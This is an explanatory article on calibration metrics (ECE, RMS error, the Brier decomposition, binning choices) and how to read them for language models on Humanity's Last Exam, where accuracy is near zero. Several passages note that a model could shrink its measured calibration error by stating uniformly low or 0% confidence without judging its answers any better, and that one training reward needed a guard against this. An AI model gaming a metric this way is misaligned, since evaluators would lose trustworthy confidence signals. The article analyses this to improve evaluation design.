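# Interpreting calibration metrics when model accuracy is near zero

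## What is a calibration error, and how do very hard benchmarks compute it?

A calibration error measures the gap between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. For example, a weather forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on seven of every ten days that received one. To measure calibration in a large language model, researchers ask it questions, have it give an answer and a percentage confidence for each, grade the answers as right or wrong, and compare the percentages with the grades.

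They usually do this on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. The calibration error takes only a few lines of code to compute, and it is fairly easy to interpret when the benchmark is moderately difficult. It is much harder to interpret when models get nearly every question wrong. For example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 2.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) correctly and had a calibration error of 89 out of a maximum of 100.

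### From stated confidence to a single number

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the benchmark's answer key. Stated confidence is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the model gives of its answer being correct when the prompt asks for one. A model is calibrated when its answers are correct as often as its stated confidence implies. For example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct.

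A model's calibration is separate from how much it knows. If a model gets one question in twenty right and states 5% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but mostly useless. A model that gets 95% right but always states 60% confidence is badly calibrated because it is underconfident. The simplest measure of the direction of miscalibration is the overconfidence gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The gap is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

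Nobody can check calibration on one answer, because a single answer is either right or wrong and never 70% right. So evaluators sort the answers into bins, groups with similar stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy in that bin. Two formulas then boil the bins down to one figure. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its size:

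ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the differences before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)² )

Both sums run over the bins. N is the total number of answers, and bin b contains n_b answers, with mean stated confidence c_b and accuracy a_b. Squaring gives bins with large errors more weight in the RMS version. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only when every bin has the same absolute gap between confidence and accuracy.

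In an invented example, a model answers ten questions. On four, it states confidences of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and gets one right. On the other six, it states confidences of 80%, 85%, 90%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and gets three right. The evaluator sorts the answers into two bins, divided at 50%.

| Bin | Answers | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 4 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
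| 50% and above | 6 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The RMS calibration error is √(0.4 × 0² + 0.6 × 40²) = √960, or about 31 points. Because the two formulas give different errors for the same ten answers, HLE's RMS figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE from another paper.

Mean stated confidence over all ten answers is 64% and accuracy is 40%, so the overconfidence gap is 24 points, the same as the ECE. The two can differ. If the model had got two of its four low-confidence answers right instead of one, accuracy would rise to 50% and the overconfidence gap would shrink to 14 points. But the lower bin would then be underconfident, with 25% confidence against 50% accuracy, and both formulas count underconfidence as error, just as they do overconfidence. The ECE would rise to 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 40 = 34 points and the RMS figure to about 35, even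 though accuracy is higher and mean confidence is closer to it.

A reliability diagram shows the calibration of each bin, which the single figure hides. Each bin is a point, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. In the first version of the example, the lower bin is exactly on the diagonal and the upper bin is 40 points below it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, drew such a diagram for HLE in a post on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It used ten equal-width bins from 0% to 100%, with error bars of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on each point, where p is the bin's accuracy and n is the number of answers in it. For the six answers in the upper bin above, this formula gives 50% plus or minus 40 points, a range that just reaches the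 model's stated confidence of 90%. Six answers are too few to estimate the bin's accuracy precisely, and the approximation is itself poor for so small a sample.

### The procedure of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One short-answer question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

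Two main papers describe the evaluation, and the procedure is nearly identical in both. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, credited to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of the contributors. The earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), includes more of the early models in its results table and describes them more bluntly.

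Before every question, the evaluators instruct the model to reply with an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. They took this format from a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues on short factual questions. The instruction covers only the format of the reply. It includes no reward for an honest score, no penalty for an inflated one, and no hint that other models had failed these questions. The model gives its score last, after arguing for its answer. Where possible, the evaluators set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini accept only a temperature of 1, so their answers vary somewhat by chance.

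A second language model then marks the reply. This judge, the 31 January 2025 version of o3-mini, receives the question, the reply and the reference answer. It records the final answer it finds in the reply, its reasoning about whether that answer matches the reference, a yes or no, and the confidence score. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. It may accept a numerical answer within a small margin, but it must mark an ambiguous or inconsistent answer as wrong. The benchmark uses a model instead of a plain text comparison because two correct answers can look quite different. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the reference answer is a fraction made of cosines and the model's answer is a ratio of cotangents. The judge uses a half-angle identity to find that the two are equal and marks the answer correct.

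The judge's instructions say to record a confidence of 100 when a reply contains no confidence score, so an answer without a percentage is counted as fully confident. If a model writes 60% beside every answer but omits the number in one reply out of ten, its recorded mean confidence is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64%, four points higher than the confidence it stated. When nearly every answer is wrong, those four points add almost entirely to the measured overconfidence. An evaluator could just as well drop such replies or ask again.

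Once every question has a mark and a confidence percentage, the evaluators compute the RMS calibration error. They give no formula of their own and use the code from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues about making image classifiers safer. Scale Labs' public leaderboard page for the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that they left the code's settings at their defaults. The choice of code is slightly odd because an image classifier computes a probability for every possible label as part of its normal operation, whereas a language model under HLE's prompt writes its percentage as text. The formula works on both kinds of number, but the result also depends on how the code draws its bins.

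### The first results and what the authors made of them

The table combines results from the two papers. All figures are for the final set of 2,500 questions, or only those without images if the model could not process images.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | all |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | all |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | all |
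| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | all |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | all |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | all |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 | 73 | text only |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4 | 80 | text only |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 | all |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | all |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | all |

Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini appear only in the preprint. The last three rows appear only in the *Nature* paper, which lists them separately because the developers of those models could have seen the questions before release. Mixing full and text-only results makes little difference here. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o has 2.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 88, and o1 has 7.8% and 84, all within a point of their results on the full benchmark.

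Accuracy scores near zero should be read with caution. The *Nature* paper reports GPT-4o's accuracy as 2.7%, plus or minus 0.6 points. It attributes the few correct answers partly to chance, since a model that failed a question once may guess it correctly on another attempt, and it warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Neither paper gives margins for the calibration errors, but these errors do differ between models of similar accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 are half a point apart in accuracy and ten points apart in calibration error. The most accurate of the eight models in the preprint, o3-mini, still has a calibration error of 80, only three points below o1's.

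Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign that models invent answers and present them as knowledge. They argue that a model with such low accuracy should recognise its uncertainty, and that confident wrong answers are "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". Scale Labs makes a stronger claim on the leaderboard page. It says the combination of errors above 80% and accuracy below 10% at the initial release was "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models".

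The *Nature* paper still reports that models often give wrong answers with high confidence and fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities, but its passage on calibration no longer uses the words "confabulation" and "hallucination". The preprint reported RMS errors above 70% "across all models", whereas the *Nature* paper reports them for most models, since GPT-5's error was 50%.

The original reading has some merit. The prompt allowed any confidence down to zero, so an error of 89 at 2.7% accuracy means that GPT-4o mostly stated very high confidence while getting about 97 of every 100 questions wrong. But the claim that models *fail to recognise* which questions are beyond them is about telling questions apart, and calibration error is a poor measure of that when practically all the questions are beyond them. Scale AI makes a related point in its post on o3 and o4-mini. Since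 most leading models of the time scored low on HLE, a model could reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence across the board, without getting any better at identifying which answers were wrong. The leaderboard seems justified in calling the error "evidence", but the error alone is not enough to call it "strong" evidence.

### Where accuracy is near zero now

These results no longer describe the best systems. In autumn 2026, the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the highest accuracy is 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39. Such top scores should not be compared too closely. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a vendor's page, points out that rankings often mix results on the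 full benchmark with results on the text-only part, and that Scale's official ranking leaves out models that use tools such as web search.

However, 22 of the 55 systems that Scale Labs lists still have an accuracy below 10%, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (5.68%, calibration error 83) and Amazon's Nova Pro (4.40%, calibration error 80). New benchmarks can also produce low accuracy by design. HLE includes only questions that leading models had failed, and anyone who builds a test that way against today's models should expect those models to score low. HLE-Rolling, a continually revised fork of HLE, is also getting harder. In an update released on 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve.

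The leaderboard also shows the problem more clearly than the original eight models did. Calibration errors vary widely among systems with moderate accuracy. For example, two systems with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% have errors of 20 and 51. The 22 systems below 10% accuracy come from developers on different continents and were trained with different methods, yet their errors all fall between 69 and 89, near the top of the scale. A model with accuracy this low could still have an error close to zero if it gave 5% confidence for every answer.

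### How much of an 80-point error is genuine?

These models may all be very overconfident, the way of measuring may raise every model's figure, or both. If both are true, the question is how much each contributes. Genuine overconfidence here means stated confidence above the model's real chance of being right, after removing measurement errors and the effects of question selection. If o3-mini states 90% confidence on a question where a system like it would succeed half the time, 40 points of that are genuine overconfidence. The genuine part of its 80-point calibration error on HLE could be more or less than 40 points.

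Four things besides genuine miscalibration can affect the 80. The evaluator's choice of bins can change the figure even if the answers stay the same. The model might also write a different percentage if the prompt were worded differently or asked for the percentage before the explanation. The selection of questions matters too, because a model could be right nine times out of ten when it writes 90%, yet a benchmark made only from the cases it gets wrong would show it confidently failing every time. Finally, where the answer key is wrong, a correct and justifiably confident answer counts as a confident mistake.

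Some of these effects may account for a point or two and others for much more. They also can't simply be added together, because good models will tend to be marked wrong on a question with a wrong reference answer, which makes that question more likely to pass the selection.

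## What does the formula measure when almost every answer is wrong?

When a model gets almost every answer wrong, its calibration error is roughly its average stated confidence, because its accuracy is too low to offset that confidence. This follows from the arithmetic, whatever made the model confident. It also partly explains why the 22 systems below 10% accuracy on the Scale Labs leaderboard have such similar errors.

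### Both formulas come down to mean stated confidence

The ECE adds up the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin. If no bin is underconfident, every difference is already zero or positive, and taking the absolute value changes nothing. The sum then splits into two:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × c_b − Σ (n_b / N) × a_b = C − A

The ECE equals the overconfidence gap, C − A, where C is the mean stated confidence over all answers and A is the accuracy over all answers. If A is close to zero, the ECE is close to C.

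Underconfident bins push the ECE above the gap between mean confidence (C) and accuracy (A), but not far when accuracy is low. A bin is underconfident only if its accuracy is higher than its mean confidence, and a model with 8% accuracy has few right answers. The ECE always lies between C − A and C + A. GPT-4o got 2.7% of HLE right, so its ECE must be within 2.7 percentage points of its mean stated confidence, whatever bins an evaluator uses.

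The RMS version needs one more step. Write d_b for the difference c_b − a_b in bin b. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, and the average of the d_b, weighted by bin size, is the overconfidence gap G. Therefore:

(RMS calibration error)² = G² + V

V is the variance of the gap across bins. In the earlier example with ten answers, G was 24 and the two bins had gaps of 0 and 40, so V = 0.4 × 24² + 0.6 × 16² = 384. Adding G² = 576 gives 960, the same figure that was under the square root before.

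V matters little when the gap is large. Suppose a model gets every answer wrong, and states 60% confidence on half of them and 100% on the other half. Its gap is 80 points, V is 20² = 400, and the RMS error is √6,800, or about 82.5. The spread adds only about 2.5 points, since a model that also got everything wrong but always stated 80% would have an RMS error of exactly 80. Slightly perversely, the model that varied its confidence looks worse.

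The same identity applies to any evaluation that uses HLE's measure. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, applies the RMS formula to 398 problems, replacing accuracy with the share of proofs that a verifier accepts.

The identity also lets us estimate a model's mean stated confidence from published results. OpenAI's o1 had 8.0% accuracy and an RMS error of 83 on HLE. The RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so o1's gap was at most 83 points and its mean confidence at most 91%. If no bin was underconfident, every bin's gap is between 0 and 1, and squaring it can't make it larger. The average gap is then at least 0.83² = 0.69, so mean confidence was at least 77%. Both limits assume that the published error covers all of the answers from a single run.

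### The error follows accuracy

A model with 8% accuracy and 93% mean confidence has a gap of 85 points between the two. If its accuracy rises to 60%, because the questions get easier or because it learns more, and its mean confidence stays at 93%, the calibration error falls by 52 points to 33, even though the model is no better at judging its own answers.

Real models can differ in both their accuracy and the confidence percentages they write, and both affect RMS error. GPT-5's accuracy on HLE was 17 points higher than o1's, and its RMS error was 33 points lower. Higher accuracy with unchanged percentages would account for only about half of that drop. The rest suggests that GPT-5 also wrote lower percentages, which is a real improvement on questions this hard.

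*HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, provides a cleaner case. On the revised items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose by 40 points and its error fell by 42. Grok 4.1's accuracy rose by 35 points and its error fell by 36. Calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose, although the revisions changed the questions and reference answers, not the models.

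There is also direct evidence that some models' stated confidence changes little with difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 5% of responses sampled from three small open models had a confidence below 50%. Even after one of the models, Qwen3-8B, was trained with a reward for well-calibrated confidence, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

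Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, in effect ran a controlled test of the same thing. The study mainly tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that processes images as well as text, on identifying the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, such as blur, glare and poor light, at three levels of severity. Across all 19 conditions, including the clean photographs, the model's mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%.

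In most conditions the model was accurate and its ECE was low. In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the model still stated 87% confidence. The ECE rose to 65 points, which is 87 minus 22, as the algebra predicts. Ferdous concludes that when stated confidence is nearly constant, the ECE depends mostly on the model's accuracy in that condition and has little to do with the confidence signal.

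Ferdous also recorded a second signal, the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. On clean photographs the two signals looked the same in a reliability diagram, but the second ranked right answers above wrong ones far better. That comparison is weaker evidence than the 65 points, because a model with 99% accuracy on 100 photographs has only one wrong answer to rank. The study is also small, with one set of photographs and one confidence prompt per model.

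### Constant answers as baselines

If a model is 8% accurate and reports 8% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is 0, provided the evaluator puts all the answers in one bin. If it reports 0% confidence in every answer, its error is 8. Neither score helps a user decide which answers to trust. Yet any of the 22 low-scoring systems on the leaderboard would have an error below 10 if it always reported 0%, while their actual errors are between 69 and 89.

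The 0% strategy is more of a problem for a leaderboard, because a model can use it without an estimate of its own accuracy. Its error always equals the model's accuracy, so it stops helping as accuracy rises. GPT-5 could have halved its HLE error from 50 to about 25 by stating 0% confidence on every answer. The most accurate system on the Scale Labs leaderboard, with 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, would have raised its error to 54.8 by doing the same.

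Developers run into the same problem when they train models to state calibrated confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model with 1 − (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns the full reward of 1. The method therefore keeps a separate reward for correct answers, so that a model can't do well by consistently giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

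### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score avoids part of this problem by scoring each answer separately. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split it into three terms while working on weather forecasts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

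- Reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)²
- Resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − A)²
- Uncertainty = A × (1 − A)

HLE's calibration figure is the RMS calibration error, which is the square root of reliability, one of the three terms. Lower reliability is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence bins, and is zero when every bin has the same accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, it is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, which here is the model's accuracy.

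At 8% accuracy, uncertainty is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and resolution can't be larger than that. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives this limit from the law of total variance. Uncertainty is the total variance of the outcomes, resolution is the part that the stated confidences account for, and the remainder can't be negative. Resolution equals uncertainty only when the answers in each bin are all right or all wrong.

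The table shows calculations for four invented models, all with 8% accuracy. The last one perfectly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but it gives 100% confidence to the right ones and 92.4% to the wrong ones, so its mean confidence is also 93%.

| Stated confidence | ECE (points) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.074 |
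| Always 0% | 8 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Always 93% | 85 | 0.723 | 0 | 0.796 |
| 100% if right, 92.4% if wrong | 85 | 0.785 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

The last two models have the same ECE. The one with perfect discrimination has the higher RMS error, 89 against 85, because its gap varies between bins. Its Brier score is better, but only by 0.011. A user could separate its right answers from its wrong ones with a single confidence threshold, which is impossible with the model that always reports 93%. Neither calibration formula captures this advantage, and the Brier score barely does, because the reliability term is much larger than the maximum possible resolution term.

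Resolution also ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. A model that gives 0% confidence to its right answers and 100% to its wrong ones has the maximum resolution and the worst possible reliability.

The other weakness is that the three-term split is exact only if all the answers in a bin have the same stated confidence. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe's *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* shows that otherwise it needs two more terms, for the variance of the forecasts within each bin and for their covariance with the outcomes. If an evaluator puts 92.4% and 100% in the same bin, the last model in the table has a resolution of zero, and its 0.011 advantage appears only in the two extra terms.

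### Reading a skill score of minus 10

Forecasters often divide the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtract the result from 1. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls this the Brier skill score. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always states the base rate scores 0. The model that always states 93% confidence scores 1 − 0.796 / 0.0736, or about −9.8.

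The model with perfect discrimination scores −9.7, which means that its squared error is almost eleven times that of someone who wrote 8% beside every answer. Its percentages still carry information, because it gives every correct answer a higher percentage than any wrong one.

The score also isn't comparable between models of different accuracy, because its denominator shrinks as accuracy falls toward zero. A model that always states 93% confidence scores about −31 at GPT-4o's 2.7% accuracy, −9.8 at 8% and −0.45 at 60%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which applies Murphy's split to reasoning models, makes the same point about the uncertainty term and restricts comparisons of it to one model on one dataset. The split is informative within those limits. The stated confidences in that study had high reliability error and low resolution, so the models were too confident and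 poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A skill score above zero requires resolution to exceed reliability. At 8% accuracy, resolution can't exceed 0.0736, so reliability must be below that, which corresponds to an RMS error of about 27 points. o1's error was 83 points, far above this limit. But the comparison is demanding, because the baseline is an imaginary forecaster who always answers 8% and so knows the accuracy in advance.

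*ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead uses a fixed baseline Brier score of 0.1875, the uncertainty term for 25% accuracy (0.25 × 0.75). Five of its fifteen models scored worse.

A bad reliability term is easy to fix in principle. According to the forecast-verification guide by Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards, but it can't improve resolution. For the model that always writes 93%, the correction replaces every 93% with 8%.

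But this works only while accuracy stays where it was when someone fitted the correction. Ferdous fitted one on clean photographs, where the model was slightly underconfident. The correction raised the stated confidences and reduced the ECE from 9 points to 0.2. On the darkest photographs, the same correction increased the ECE from 65 points to 76. A correction fitted on ordinary questions could easily increase a model's ECE on HLE too.

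### Is a high error evidence of hallucination?

Phan and colleagues read the high calibration errors on HLE as a sign of confabulation or hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, object that calibration error "is not a proper hallucination metric". They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood and give two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence hallucinates every time but has a calibration error of 0%. One that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has an error of 100%.

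Both cases are sound, but only the first is a problem at near-zero accuracy, because the second requires a model that is nearly always right. When accuracy is 8%, underconfidence can contribute at most 8 points to the ECE, so an ECE of 80 must come mostly from high confidence in answers that the judge marked wrong. In that range, Phan and colleagues' interpretation is fairly well supported, and Kalai and colleagues' description, "loosely" indicative, is a little too weak.

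The first case shows why a low calibration error isn't evidence that a model rarely hallucinates, and why the metric is a bad way to rank models by hallucination. Suppose two models both get 92% of the questions wrong, and one states 10% confidence in every answer while the other states 90%. Their calibration errors are 2 and 82 percentage points, but they give the same number of false answers, so they hallucinate equally often by Kalai and colleagues' definition.

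Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a false answer still counts as a hallucination when the model flags it as doubtful. For a user who reads the percentages, the first model is much safer. Kalai and colleagues reply that it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly when users disregard low-confidence warnings.

Calibration error also can't support the interpretation in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models are confabulating. Confabulation suggests that a model made something up, but a confident wrong answer might also come from one slip in a long derivation or from a faulty answer key. All three raise the calibration error by the same amount.

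Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring instead of adding another metric. HLE's accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t / (1 − t) for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model with 8% accuracy that acted on a confidence of 93% would answer every question and average 0.08 − 0.92 × 9 = −8.2 points per question. If it acted on a confidence of 8%, it would decline every question and score 0.

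## How much do the bins change the number?

Bins can change a calibration error a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets all of them right, then answers another 100 with 98% confidence and gets 88 right. In separate bins, each group is off by 10 points, so the error is 10 points. In a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 94%, so the error is 0. But if a model states 93% confidence on every question and gets 8% right, any sensible choice of bins gives an error of about 85 points.

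### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals of the same length, such as ten of 10 points each. They are easy to plot, but answers are rarely spread evenly across them. If a model's stated confidence is 90% or more on 2,300 of 2,500 answers, the other nine bins contain only 200 answers in total.

To make equal-count bins, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and puts the first 100 in one bin, the next 100 in another, and so on. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, proposed this for systems that do tasks such as tagging words by part of speech. The probabilities from these systems cluster near 0 and 1, so equal-width bins in the middle of the scale contain few examples and their accuracy is very noisy. With n answers in every equal-count bin, the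 standard error of each bin's accuracy is at most 0.5/√n.

Language models complicate this because they tend to write round numbers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models on six question sets. In one set, each model guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and DeepSeek-V3 rounded their probabilities every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time.

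Round numbers often fall exactly on the edge between two equal-width bins. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for answers with exactly 100% confidence, because they regard claims of absolute certainty as distinct. Their formula groups a confidence of exactly 90% with the 80s, but their plots group it with the 90s. For the model with 90% and 98% answers, the formula's grouping gives an error of 10 and the plots' grouping gives an error of 0.

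Equal-count bins have a different problem with round numbers. If 1,500 answers all state 95%, they fill fifteen bins of 100, and their confidences don't determine which answer goes in which bin. The bins then differ only by chance or by the order of the answers in the file.

Studies calculate calibration error differently partly because of software defaults. The *Calibration Error* function in TorchMetrics, a widely used library, defaults to 15 equal-width bins and absolute differences, with the RMS formula as an option. Purposes also differ, since equal-width bins suit a diagram and equal-count bins give steadier estimates. Scale AI's *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses equal-width bins in its HLE diagram, but HLE's calibration error is calculated with equal-count bins, so the diagram doesn't show that calculation.

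For image classifiers, these choices can change which method scores best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared ways of correcting a classifier's confidence and found that their ranking changed drastically with the calibration measure. The paper recommends bins with equal numbers of predictions because the ranking then changed less as the number of bins varied.

### Wide bins hide errors and narrow bins add noise

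A wide bin can mix underconfident and overconfident answers, so their errors cancel out, as in the first example. Merging bins can therefore lower a calibration error but never raise it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* found that models corrected with popular methods were less calibrated than researchers had reported, and that the usual techniques couldn't estimate how miscalibrated those models were.

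Narrow bins have the opposite bias. In a bin of 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time might get 46 or 55 right by luck, and the formula counts the difference from 50 as miscalibration. This difference is typically about √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the true accuracy and n is the number of answers in the bin. For bins of 100 answers, it is 5 points at 50% accuracy and 1.6 points at 2.7%, which was GPT-4o's accuracy on HLE. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have an RMS error of about that size.

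The table illustrates this with three invented models that each answer 2,500 questions. The second and third are perfectly calibrated. Each figure is the square root of the expected squared error, in points.

| Answers per bin | Always states 93%, 8% right | Always states 50%, 50% right | Always states 2.7%, 2.7% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (one bin) | 85.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
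| 10 | 85.4 | 15.8 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 89.2 | 50.0 | 16.2 |

The noise is a serious problem for the calibrated models but barely affects the overconfident one, because it adds to the *squared* error. At 8% accuracy and 100 answers per bin, the noise is 2.7 points, which raises the overconfident model's error only from 85 points to √(85² + 2.7²) = 85.04.

In simulations, the usual binned estimate can be too high or too low, depending on the model, the number of answers and the number of bins, and the bias is strongest for perfectly calibrated models. Nguyen and O'Connor call choosing a fair bin size "a major unsolved issue", since large bins make a model look better calibrated and small bins make it look worse.

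### Estimators that correct for the bins

One remedy, from weather forecasting, is to estimate the noise and subtract it. For each bin, the evaluator takes the squared difference between confidence and accuracy and subtracts a(1 − a)/(n − 1), where a is now the bin's observed accuracy. This term is an unbiased estimate of how much noise adds to the squared difference. For a calibrated model the result averages zero, though it can be slightly negative in a particular sample. For the model that always states 93%, the correction lowers the RMS error by about 0.04 points.

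Another remedy is to replace bins with smoothing. To estimate accuracy at 80% confidence, a kernel estimator averages the outcomes of all answers, giving the most weight to those with stated confidence close to 80%. There are no bin edges, so it no longer matters which side of an edge 90% falls on. The evaluator still has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and faces the same trade-off as before, since a wider kernel reduces noise but blurs real differences.

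A cumulative estimator avoids the choice of bins. The evaluator sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus outcome, divides it by the number of answers, and reports its largest distance from zero. For a model that is overconfident throughout, the total climbs more or less steadily and ends at mean confidence minus accuracy. With 93% mean confidence and 8% accuracy, that is again 85 percentage points.

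All of these methods are improvements in general, and none of them would change how anyone reads an error above 80.

### When the bins matter

If every bin is overconfident, the ECE equals the overconfidence gap, so changing the bins doesn't change it. The RMS error does depend on the bins. It is smallest when all the answers are in one bin, where it equals the gap, and largest when each answer has its own bin, where it equals the square root of the Brier score. Other binnings fall in between because averaging within a bin can't increase the mean squared difference.

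For a model that always states 93% and gets 8% right, the limits are 85 and 89. For one that always states 92% and gets 2.7% right, roughly as GPT-4o does, they are 89 and 91. For one that always states 50% and is right half the time, they are 0 and 50.

Sampling error is also small at low accuracy. With 2,500 questions and 8% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy is about half a point, and the calibration error of a model with nearly constant confidence has about the same standard error. A one-point difference between two models on HLE means very little, but sampling error and the choice of bins can't explain the ten-point difference between DeepSeek-R1 and o1.

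Bins start to matter when the calibration error is small. Han and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that these models nearly always solve. o4-mini got 96.9% right with a mean confidence of 99%, a gap of 2.1 points, and the published RMS error is 3. With 100 answers per bin, noise alone contributes 1.7 points, and combining it with the gap gives √(2.1² + 1.7²) = 2.7. So the difference between the gap and the published error could be entirely noise and rounding. As models improve, this will affect more results on hard benchmarks too. Noise accounts for only about half a point of the 20-point error of the best-calibrated system on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but it would account for most of an error of 6.

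The bins also matter when confidence is spread out, though less than one might expect. Suppose a model's confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and it gets 20% right at every level. The RMS error is 30 points with one bin, 39 with two equal-width bins, 41.2 with five, and 41.5 with ten. The ECE is 30 with one or two bins and 34 with five or ten. One or two bins are too few for a model like this, but using twenty instead of ten would barely change either metric and would add noise.

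### HLE's scoring function

*HLE-Verified*, which follows the official HLE code, gives the call to HLE's scoring function as calib_err(c, y; p = 2, β = 100). Here c is the list of stated confidences on a scale from 0 to 1, y is the list of outcomes, and p = 2 selects the squared differences of the RMS formula. Nguyen and O'Connor, who introduced β, define it as the target bin size, so β = 100 means a target of 100 answers per bin. *HLE-Verified* calls β a "smoothing parameter", which is loosely true because bigger bins smooth more.

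Hendrycks and colleagues, whose *PixMix* code HLE uses, computed the error with "adaptive binning", their term for equal-count bins, and cited Nguyen and O'Connor for the method. The original algorithm draws the bins in three steps and then applies the RMS formula to all of them:

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence, from lowest to highest.
2. Put the first β answers in bin 1, the next β in bin 2, and so on.
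3. If the last bin has fewer than β answers, merge it with the one before.

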